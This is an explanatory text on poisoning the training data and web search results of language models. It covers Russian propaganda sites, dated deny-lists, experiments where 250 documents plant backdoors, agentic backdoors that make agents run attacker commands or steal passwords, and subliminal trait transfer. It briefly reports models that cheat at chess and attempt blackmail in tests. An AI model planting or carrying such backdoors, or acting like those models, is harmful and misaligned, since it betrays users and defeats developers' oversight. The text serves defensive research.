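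The choice of questions matters even more. Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda sites in 34 answers, almost all from Microsoft's Copilot. All 34 came from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers attribute the links to *data voids*, topics that reliable sources barely cover, so the chatbot uses whatever it can find.

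GDI deliberately asked about such topics. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim that appeared on Russian state-aligned sites but not in mainstream news. Across eight answers, Mistral sometimes stated the claim as fact and sometimes found no evidence for it. The high rates in GDI's audit therefore reflect a chatbot's weakest subjects. Greene and Shapiro's rate better reflects what most people asking about Ukraine would see, and it was even lower for ordinary questions not drawn from propaganda.

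The data-void explanation doesn't absolve the network of responsibility. A publisher that produces 10,000 articles a day will fill many gaps, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. If someone invents an event, no reliable source will have covered it.

### Effects through training and through live search

A hostile page can reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. A developer may include it in the training data, in which case it can affect the model for as long as people use it. Or the chatbot may find the page through a web search while answering a question, without any change to the model. Blocking a site from search takes effect at once, while blocking it from training helps only models trained later.

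Most of the evidence so far concerns chatbots' live web searches. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a web page falsely ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Chatbots were repeating the ranking less than 24 hours later. That is too soon for developers to have trained and released new models on the page, although Schneier's title refers to training data. The chatbots that linked to Pravda sites in Alyukov and colleagues' audit were also connected to search engines.

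A claim in an answer without a link may still have come from a web search. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. To check whether the claim came from training, researchers could turn search off and ask again. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the suspect pages and one without, and compare the answers.

Models that anyone can download are easier to study, because researchers can run them without a search engine. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested several of these models on Russian disinformation and found that the make-up of the training text, the languages it covered and the form of the question mattered more than the culture a model supposedly came from. This supports the idea that training data affects such answers, but all of a model's training data is a far broader influence than one network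 of websites.

### How web datasets filter addresses

FineWeb is Hugging Face's large open dataset of English web text. It comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit collects in regular snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) lists address filtering as the first processing step, before software extracts the text, checks the language and removes low-quality or duplicate pages. The multilingual version applies the same step to almost 100 snapshots, and *FineWeb2* (2025) describes the step's purpose as removing adult content.

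Both follow a method from *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which documents its deny-list in more detail. The list had about 4.6 million addresses, with these among the categories:

| Category | Addresses |
|---|---|
| Adult | 4,516,478 |
| Phishing and malicious software | 42,445 |
| Dating | 3,829 |
| Sites with some adult content | 153 |

About 98% of the addresses were therefore for adult sites. These categories don't include propaganda or deliberately faulty training text. Lists of this kind come from internet filters for schools and universities. One widely used example, UT1, contains whole domains and individual page addresses. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), people and automated programs add entries, and its maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week.

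The developers of TildeOpen, a model covering 34 European languages, added the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions to their blocklist. To their knowledge, nobody had filtered Russian state propaganda out of training data before. Because of the cost, they didn't train a second model without the filter, and they didn't test the finished model for political bias, so it is unclear how much the filter changed the model's answers.

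### Ways around a deny-list

The operators of a network with 190 sites can easily register one more, and crawlers can collect the new site's pages until someone adds it to the blocklist.

Hostile text can also spread to sites that nobody would block. *TildeOpen LLM* refers to a 2025 investigation that found Wikipedia pages citing the Pravda network. Blocking the network removes the original article but not a Wikipedia sentence based on it. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, describes false stories that spread across fringe websites until AI systems pick them up. Demos warns of people planting false material on sites that look reliable.

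Filtering documents by content instead of address could catch some of this material. For *SWARM* (2026), researchers searched for twenty pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages on four search engines. Annotators labelled the collection's 2,183 documents by whether they supported the narrative. Developers can use the labels to test software that detects propaganda in text.

GDI tested blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Material from those sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and in only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but the test shows that a list can block its targets almost perfectly without clearly improving the answers.

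If a gardening forum relays Poison Fountain's faulty text through hidden links, the crawler receives it from the forum's address, so blocking Poison Fountain's own site has no effect. Blocking the forum also removes years of useful advice. A blocklist can include individual pages instead, but the relaying software can keep generating new ones.

### Why entries need dates

A domain may be trustworthy for years before its owner sells it or lets the registration lapse, as happened with many of the domains behind LAION-400M's links. A dataset built from old snapshots may contain pages from both owners. Suppose the gardening forum changes hands on 1 March 2025, and the buyer fills it with propaganda. A useful entry might look like this:

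| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Domain | garden-forum.example |
| Block pages crawled from | 1 March 2025 |
| Block pages crawled until | No end date |
| Reason | New owner publishes propaganda |
| Evidence | Saved pages from before and after the sale |
| Last checked | 5 November 2026 |

The software removes a page if its domain is on the list and

start date ≤ crawl date < end date

A blocklist with dates can keep a page about pruning apple trees from a 2015 snapshot while removing anything crawled after the domain was sold. Without dates, the list has to block both or neither. An end date allows pages from a later, honest owner while keeping the propaganda blocked.

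The rule uses the crawl date because the new owner can backdate an article but can't add it to a snapshot Common Crawl made in 2015. The dataset's provenance record should also include the deny-list's digest, since a list that changes several times a week may give different results on Monday and Friday.

Some datasets already check consent as of a fixed date. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) explains that the makers of the French-led Lucie dataset removed web pages from sites that barred Common Crawl's crawler as of July 2024 or had no robots.txt file. This records when they checked, but it applies a site's permissions at that time to pages of different ages. If a domain had changed hands, the new owner's choice would determine whether the old owner's writing stayed in the dataset.

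### Allow-lists compared with deny-lists

Deny-lists exclude few pages. RefinedWeb's matched 6.04 million of the 832 million pages it was tested on, or 0.73%. An allow-list would exclude far more, especially from small sites and in languages with few established publishers.

Even a deny-list can wrongly block a lot of good text. RefinedWeb's developers inspected every domain that matched theirs more than 4,000 times and found fewer than 100 harmless ones, including blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites. These accounted for a significant share of the matches. A small blog listed by mistake would have escaped that check and stayed blocked. An allow-list makes such mistakes harder to find, because it doesn't show whether someone rejected a missing blog or never considered it.

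Someone also has to decide which sites go on the blocklist. A school filter's maintainer may never have intended to shape what language models learn. The EU's sanctions have a clearer basis, since its Council adopted them and a court upheld them. TildeOpen's developers describe following them as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. But they also chose on their own to remove Russian-language material on subjects such as the war in Ukraine and gay rights, because Russian law suppresses opposing views. They acknowledge that the strict filtering may have excluded forums and other records of ordinary Russian discussion.

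Legal bans don't always keep an outlet's content out of live search either. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that chatbots still provide material from outlets under EU sanctions.

For a dataset drawn from the whole web, a deny-list with dates and a way to appeal is more practical. An allow-list suits a small fine-tuning set or a company's search database, where staff can examine every source. For sites where the public can post, the allow-list should still specify pages or authors rather than the whole site, because allowing all of Reddit would also have admitted the rabies story.

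### Poisoning as self-defence

Some people who poison data see themselves as victims of crawlers. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes programs that trap a crawler in endless pages of nonsense when the crawler ignores robots.txt. One developer argues that every page a crawler takes costs the AI company money. Opponents of scraping hope such costs will push companies to ask permission or pay. Some artists use Nightshade, a program from the University of Chicago that subtly alters pictures so that models trained on them learn the wrong associations.

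The argument is strongest when a crawler has ignored a clear request. Someone who obeys robots.txt never receives the forum plugin's faulty text, so the harm falls mainly on those who broke the rule. False posts on Reddit, however, can mislead anyone who uses a search engine, including people who have nothing to do with AI companies. Wilkowski (2026) accepts in *AI poisoning* that people can often manipulate AI systems, but doubts that this counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

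EU law already provides a form of consent. Companies may mine copyrighted works for data unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable way, and providers of general-purpose AI models must have a policy for respecting those opt-outs. They are also expected, under an official code of practice, to give copyright owners a way to complain. But an opt-out puts the burden on the owner, and developers who reuse someone else's crawl may not check for opt-outs themselves. TildeOpen's developers say they relied on the original collectors to check.

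Stricter rules could also hurt people who crawl the web for other reasons. In a Techdirt article, Tori Noble objects to efforts to build publishers' business models into internet standards, because journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive depend on automated access. Noble accepts that AI crawlers can slow websites down or knock them offline. A rule that distinguished archiving a page from training on it would address some of these concerns if crawlers obeyed it.

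### AI research agents and manipulated datasets

Blocking whole sites is little use when hostile data sits on a host that everyone needs. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether AI research agents would use altered datasets from GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework. These agents find data, analyse it and write up the results with little supervision. The altered data misleads the agent during its work without changing the underlying model, so the attack is more like poisoning search results than poisoning training data.

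The researchers made two false versions of real datasets on each of five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. One version contradicted the original finding and the other exaggerated it. The hiring data ended in 2021, for example, so they added invented studies from later years. Each version came with a description arguing for the false conclusion. To avoid misleading the public, they kept the files private and altered the hosts' replies so that the files looked public to the agents.

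Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) received research questions that didn't mention any dataset. They downloaded the false data in 84% of the 450 trials. In just under half of the trials, they presented the false findings without any caveat. Gemini did so in 62% of its trials, Claude in 55% and Codex in 31%.

The agents flagged a problem in only 6% of trials, and usually attributed it to error rather than manipulation. Some doubted the genuine dataset because the false one's description contained criticism of the genuine dataset's methods. Instructing the agents to be more critical reduced the attack's success, partly because they downloaded the false data less often, but they didn't become reliably better at recognising it.

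The researchers then tried two defences, with 150 trials for each condition. In the first, they told the agent to behave like a careful, sceptical scientist. In the second, they added a "provenance audit" of each dataset, in which the agent looked for papers that used it, checked its popularity, looked for odd statistics, compared it with related datasets and considered whether someone had manipulated it.

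| | No defence | Sceptical scientist | Provenance audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the false data | 86% | 81% | 40% |
| Attack succeeded fully or partly | 77% | 55% | 9% |
| Agent flagged the data | 8% | 31% | 77% |

With the audit, none of the 150 trials ended in a false finding without a caveat, though the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. The audit also advised against genuine datasets in three cases because their numbers had real oddities.

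Disagreement with related datasets was the best predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by odd statistics. Both signs come from the data's content, so we can learn little about signed provenance records from the audit's success. An attacker might respond by inventing more plausible numbers or choosing a subject with no comparable data. Popularity is easy to fake because three of the four hosts count downloads by a dataset's own owner. The researchers didn't test the audit against an attacker who had prepared for it, and all five subjects were social questions on which evidence is often disputed.

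Signatures alone wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker can present the altered copy as a new and improved dataset and sign it from their own account. Blocking that account would help only until the attacker opened another. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest having trusted third parties certify that a dataset is real, which would require checking how the data was collected as well as who uploaded it.

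## The 250-document experiments: how little poison a model needs

A deny-list can remove most hostile pages from a dataset and still miss some, so developers need to know how many such pages it takes to harm a model. Researchers used to express this as a percentage of the training data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported a fixed number instead. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, however much clean data the models trained on.

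### Training 72 models

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch. They used about 20 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

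A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a made-up trigger word and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce nonsense. To measure this, the researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of *n* tokens,

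perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that a model gives to token *i*. Random text contains many improbable tokens, so its perplexity is high. Souly and colleagues counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of the larger datasets:

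| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

The team also continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective, possibly because the model needs several steps to learn the behaviour.

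For fine-tuning, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The researchers fitted a formula to the results, with *n* for the size of the dataset and *β* for the number of poisoned examples:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

According to this formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to achieve the same success rate with a dataset of 100,000 examples as with one of 1,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

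They repeated the German experiment by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The number needed depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. In the smallest dataset, it ranged from 20 examples at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest. Because the number varies with this setting, which an attacker usually can't choose, 250 documents is not an exact threshold for every model.

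### Why the count matters more than the percentage

Earlier experiments on poisoning a model's initial training had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Anthropic, in its summary of the study, calls such percentages unrealistic because they imply volumes of poison that would probably never exist. Poisoning now looks easier as models grow, where it had seemed harder, because a larger crawl takes in more pages that an attacker could alter and the attacker doesn't need to alter more of them.

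Getting 250 documents into a dataset still takes work, although an attacker can sometimes do it cheaply by buying expired domains. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text posted in a web page's comments has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 192,000 pages to get 250 of them in, which software could automate.

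Clean data can even make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an outdated bird name. The model answered Michael's later questions in a 19th-century style only 8.1% of the time. When they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern names, the rate rose to 71.9%. They suggest that the contrast taught the model to associate the old style with Michael rather than with birds. An auditor who tests a suspicious file by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude it is harmless.

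The percentage of poisoned data still matters for attacks that aim to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the loss of general quality rises with the poisoned share *ε*, approximately as *Cε*ᵃ, where *C* and *a* depend on the model and its training. Larger datasets therefore probably make it harder for Poison Fountain to achieve its aim of damaging AI models in general.

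### Later training and more complex behaviour

Producing nonsense is a simple behaviour and does limited harm. Developers also train a model further before releasing it, and Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Their smaller tests suggest that some would not. After they fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 models on 100 examples of the correct behaviour, the German backdoor worked less than 30% of the time. Similar training almost eliminated it from Pythia.

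*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. The researchers poisoned only the initial training data, then gave the models clean training in following instructions, safety and computer tasks. The table gives the percentage of test prompts containing a rare trigger that led the finished agent to issue the command at least once in 32 attempts.

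| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0% | Not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With a different trigger, 250 documents also failed against the largest model, so 250 is not enough for every backdoor. The results also fit neither theory well, because the same 50,000 documents had very different effects on the three models, and the highest percentage did not produce the strongest effect. But each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs with more poison varied widely.

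The attack did survive clean training when Hu and colleagues poisoned roughly 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. With a trigger that occurs in ordinary requests, the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts for 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Developers therefore can't rely on later training to remove every backdoor, and larger models may be more vulnerable.

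*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning experiments with a backdoor that makes an agent steal passwords. It also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 of them.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones. If a developer inspects a randomly chosen fraction *f*, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

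*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)²⁵⁰

For *f* = 0.012, or 1.2%, *P* is about 95%, but this requires reading 12 million documents. At one minute per document, 100 people would need about a year.

The reviewers also have to recognise the poison. Pages of random tokens are easy to spot, but a false statement in a normal-looking article isn't, and some harmful data has no visible sign. If reviewers recognise only one poisoned document in ten, they have to inspect about 12% of the dataset for the same 95% chance.

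On average, the 1.2% sample contains three poisoned documents, which leaves 247 in the dataset. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, but to get down to 100 by sampling, the developer would have to inspect 60% of the dataset and recognise every poisoned document in that portion. Finding even one can still be useful if it leads to the rest. In their experiment, a text search for the trigger would have found all 250. A more careful attacker could vary the wording, though the developer might still be able to trace the documents to the same source using provenance records.

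### Filters and false alarms

Software can check every document, but a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of a billion documents produces a million false alarms and catches at most 250 poisoned documents. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem in software that checks the documents a chatbot looks up.

Real filters can have much higher error rates. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for data that combines pictures and text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught an average of 98.4% of the poison and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean examples. At those rates, the filter would wrongly flag 54 million documents in a billion and miss four of the 250 poisoned ones.

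A developer could instead delete everything the filter flags without checking it. This would remove 5.4% of the data, a loss many developers could accept. An attacker would then have to submit about 15,600 poisoned documents to get 250 past the filter. This would be a strong defence if the filter worked as well on ordinary web text and against attackers who had studied it.

Tests on text are less encouraging. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones and tried several filters, most of which found none. The filters developers already use select for quality, and poisoned text may be of high quality. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), the quality filter behind DCLM-baseline, a large web dataset, accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of English pages from the raw crawl, so such a filter would increase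 the poison's share of the data.

### Training many models that vote

Instead of finding the poison, a developer can limit how much harm it does. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a way to do this for classifiers, such as models that read road signs:

1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of *k* groups, based only on the example's content.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
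3. All *k* models classify a new picture, and the answer with the most votes wins.

A poisoned example reaches only one model, so in the worst case it changes one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the winner's lead falls by two. The number of added examples that cannot change the answer is therefore at least

*ρ* = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down

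with one vote taken off the lead if a tie would go to the runner-up. Suppose 40 of 51 models vote "stop" and 11 vote "speed limit". The lead is 29, so *ρ* is 14. Even if an attacker adds 14 poisoned pictures and each one flips a vote, "stop" still wins by 26 to 25. Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poison looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, because the models that received no poison never learned the trigger.

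To tolerate 250 added documents, the winner needs a lead of about 500 votes, which takes at least 500 models even if they all agree. If 80% vote for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, the lead is 60% of the votes, so the developer needs about 830 models.

Each extra model leaves less data for the others. In Levine and Feizi's tests, half the test pictures could withstand at least the number of changes shown here:

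| Task | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Road signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting works well for digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. For road signs, doubling the number of models made them so inaccurate that they often disagreed, and the guarantee got weaker. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may be little room for improvement.

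### Why voting doesn't suit large language models

Dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 models gives each one 520 million. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size the developer wanted. Every answer would also require running all 500 models.

Voting on text is also harder than voting on labels, because two models can give the same advice in different words, which splits the vote. The models can vote on one token at a time instead, but each has to wait for the result before continuing.

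Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, made the method work for fine-tuning. They divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a billion-parameter model. For the typical test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the group choose a different tool. The group chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Training all 500 copies took less than two hours on one GPU, but answering a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, unless the copies ran in parallel on many GPUs.

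This could suit a small fine-tuning set where a slow answer is acceptable. But all 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so poison in that model's original training data could affect every vote, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### What signed provenance adds

Signed provenance can reduce the number of people able to insert the 250 documents, though it can't identify the documents themselves. Suppose 99% of the billion documents come from publishers the developer trusts, and signatures confirm that nobody has altered the files since. The developer can then concentrate on the other 10 million. A filter with a 0.1% false-positive rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms there, which one person could check in about a month at a minute each.

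Provenance could also make voting more effective. If the developer assigns documents to groups by publisher instead of by content, a publisher who supplies all 250 poisoned documents affects only one model. The guarantee then holds up to a certain number of dishonest publishers, however many documents each one supplies. An attacker could publish under many names, so the developer would still have to decide which names belong to separate, real organisations.

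Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the origin of training data as part of an agent's security. But they consider checking an agent's commands before execution more practical, because nobody can guarantee clean data.

A trusted contributor can easily supply enough poison. In the household repairs example, one worker could write 250 poisoned answers, which would be 5% of the 5,000 that the hired tradespeople wrote. Removing every anonymous source from the dataset would leave those answers in place. Fewer than 100 poisoned examples were enough to poison GPT-3.5.

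## Subliminal learning: harmful data that looks clean

An electrician could in principle spot poisoned repair answers, because each one contains bad advice. But developers increasingly use language models to write fine-tuning data, and a model can pass on a trait through text that contains nothing wrong. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes this effect. A *teacher* model with a trait, such as a preference for owls, writes data about something else. A *student* model trains on that data and acquires the trait.

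### Owls in lists of numbers

In the best-known experiment, researchers used a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before any question) to tell the teacher model that it loved owls. They then gave it short lists of numbers to continue and threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining replies, without giving it the system prompt. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that such students chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

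Code and worked solutions to maths problems also carried preferences, though less consistently. Cloud and colleagues then fine-tuned teachers to behave badly in general. These teachers passed on the behaviour through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary prose by having a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. As a control, they trained other students on paraphrases that the same model wrote without the system prompt. Students of the teacher prompted to love dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than the control students did. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and only two or three points for elephants and wolves. The result for owls was not statistically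 significant.

The dolphin-loving teacher also paraphrased insults, such as a sentence calling dolphins vicious bullies. The students still came to prefer dolphins, by 18.1 points, although a reviewer who read the paraphrases would expect the opposite.

### Why the two models usually need the same base

The effect largely disappears if teacher and student start from different models. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives the mathematics for a student that learns to copy the teacher's outputs. It goes roughly like this:

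1. Teacher and student start with the same weights. Learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount, *Δ*.
2. This slightly alters the teacher's outputs on other inputs too, including unrelated ones. On input *x* the output changes by about *J*ₓ*Δ*, where *J*ₓ is a table showing how strongly each weight affects each output.
3. The student trains to copy the altered outputs. Its first step moves its weights in a direction *d*, which is approximately the average of *J*ₓᵀ*J*ₓ*Δ* over the training inputs.
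4. Multiplying the two directions together shows whether the student is moving towards the teacher:

*Δ* · *d* ≈ average of ‖*J*ₓ*Δ*‖²

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or sideways if the trait made no difference to these outputs. The argument holds even if the inputs have no connection with the trait. It fails if the student starts from different weights, because *Δ* no longer describes the difference between the two models.

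The theorem covers one small training step and doesn't predict how much of the trait will transfer. A small experiment shows that the amount can be large. The researchers took a network that reads handwritten digits, added some extra outputs with no assigned meaning, and trained this teacher only on digits. A student with the same starting weights then learned to copy only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student could then read digits far better than chance, although it had never trained on any.

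*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect in language models to a single direction in the model's internal activity. The system prompt pushes the teacher in that direction, and training pushes the student the same way. Different models represent "owl" by different directions, so the push has little meaning in another model. This account also predicts which traits transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested, pushing the model directly never produced a preference for the animal, and neither did subliminal training.

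### Traits that matter more than owls

Dubiński and colleagues wanted to know whether more complicated traits could spread this way. In all three experiments below, the teacher and student shared a base model.

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Trained student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number sequences | French in 23.5% of such prompts | 0.0% with male names |
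| Cheats in a computer chess game | Number sequences | Cheated in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |
| Counts letters accurately | Answers to unrelated requests | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |

The French rule is a backdoor, and the student learned part of it from data that contained neither names nor French. For the chess experiment, the researchers also trained students on numbers from an unaltered teacher and from teachers altered at random. Those students cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers doesn't by itself explain the result.

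An ordinary dataset file is less dangerous than these results suggest. In the chess experiment and the main French one, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. Publishers rarely include these probabilities. A version of the French experiment with plain number sequences used 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. But the letter-counting student learned from ordinary text.

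Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depended on LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model, and vanished when training updated all the model's weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% without it.

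*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the LoRA tests, tuning the learning rate separately for each setting. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest possible LoRA matrices named cats 87% of the time, and a student whose weights were all trained did so only 3% of the time. But training all the weights also passed on the preference when the researchers supplied far more sequences. They conclude that the effect isn't limited to LoRA, and that measures developers use to keep fine-tuning from changing a model too much can strengthen it. Developers therefore can't rely on their training settings for protection.

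### Transfer between different model families

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that using another company's model as the teacher isn't enough to prevent subliminal learning, because a shared base isn't always necessary. The teachers had a hidden liking for a particular country, politician or religion while they wrote short answers to general questions. The researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject, but students from several other model families still acquired the liking.

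The researchers then tried 11 defences that work on the data. They gave one filtering model a full description of the attack and its target, and had another model rewrite every answer. None of the defences reliably stopped the attack. Unlike the backdoors that need only about 250 documents, this attack grew stronger as the poisoned share of the dataset rose, so mixing in clean data should weaken it.

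But this data may not be as clean as it looks. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often identify the hidden subject by reading the dataset, and other researchers attribute the transfer between model families to such clues. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, suspects that the filters missed indirect associations, such as London with rain. If so, this is ordinary learning from faint hints, and may differ from the transfer seen with number sequences. Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer of number-based preferences between different base models.

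In both cases, a developer can't remove an unwanted trait by removing the suspicious records. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes this in Gemini 3 Flash. After fine-tuning, the model often doubted that the year was 2026 and attempted blackmail in an artificial test. The researchers trained the base model on two sets of answers to 10,000 questions from another project. Both traits appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but mostly didn't when the researchers used the project's original answers, which came from other companies' models.

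They then looked for the questions responsible. For the date problem, these were questions where either set of answers mentioned a date, about 7% of the total. Deleting them had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with the other models' answers removed the trait. Conmy found the same pattern with openly available models:

| Training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 4.7% |
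| All of the teacher's answers | 25.8% |
| The 4.2% of answers related to role-play deleted | 26.2% |
| Those answers rewritten by a model that rarely blackmails | 8.7% |

In both studies the teacher and student had different starting weights, so subliminal learning in the strict sense is unlikely to explain the results. But the studies support the conclusion that a developer may learn more from knowing which model wrote an answer than from reading it.

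### Recording which model wrote the data

Suppose the repairs company asks a language model called HomeHelp to write 10,000 more answers. The company can add the model to the file's provenance record as another dependency, with details like these:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Generating model | HomeHelp 2.1, digest 5b20… |
| Its base model | e6b3… |
| System prompt | Saved copy, with its digest |
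| Questions | Digest of the file of 10,000 questions |
| Settings and date | Sampling settings; 12 October 2026 |
| Later changes | Each model or program that selected or rewrote answers |
| Signer | The service that ran the model |

Knowing the base model is useful even if nobody has reported a problem. The repairs model also started from e6b3…, so HomeHelp's answers could pass on traits that have left no visible sign. The company could greatly reduce that risk by choosing a generator with a different base, but faint hints in the text could still pass traits on.

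If someone later finds that HomeHelp 2.1 has a backdoor, a deny-list can include its digest, 5b20…, and software would then remove every answer whose record lists that model as writer or rewriter. The software could also search for models fine-tuned on HomeHelp's output, since they may have inherited the backdoor and passed it on. If a provider runs a model on its own servers and releases no digest, the deny-list entry would need the provider's name, the version and the affected dates.

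A rule of this kind removes all of the model's answers, so it is more promising than the deletions in the Gemini experiments, which left the teacher's other answers in place. But it would discard a lot of good data, because nobody could tell which of the 10,000 answers carried the trait.

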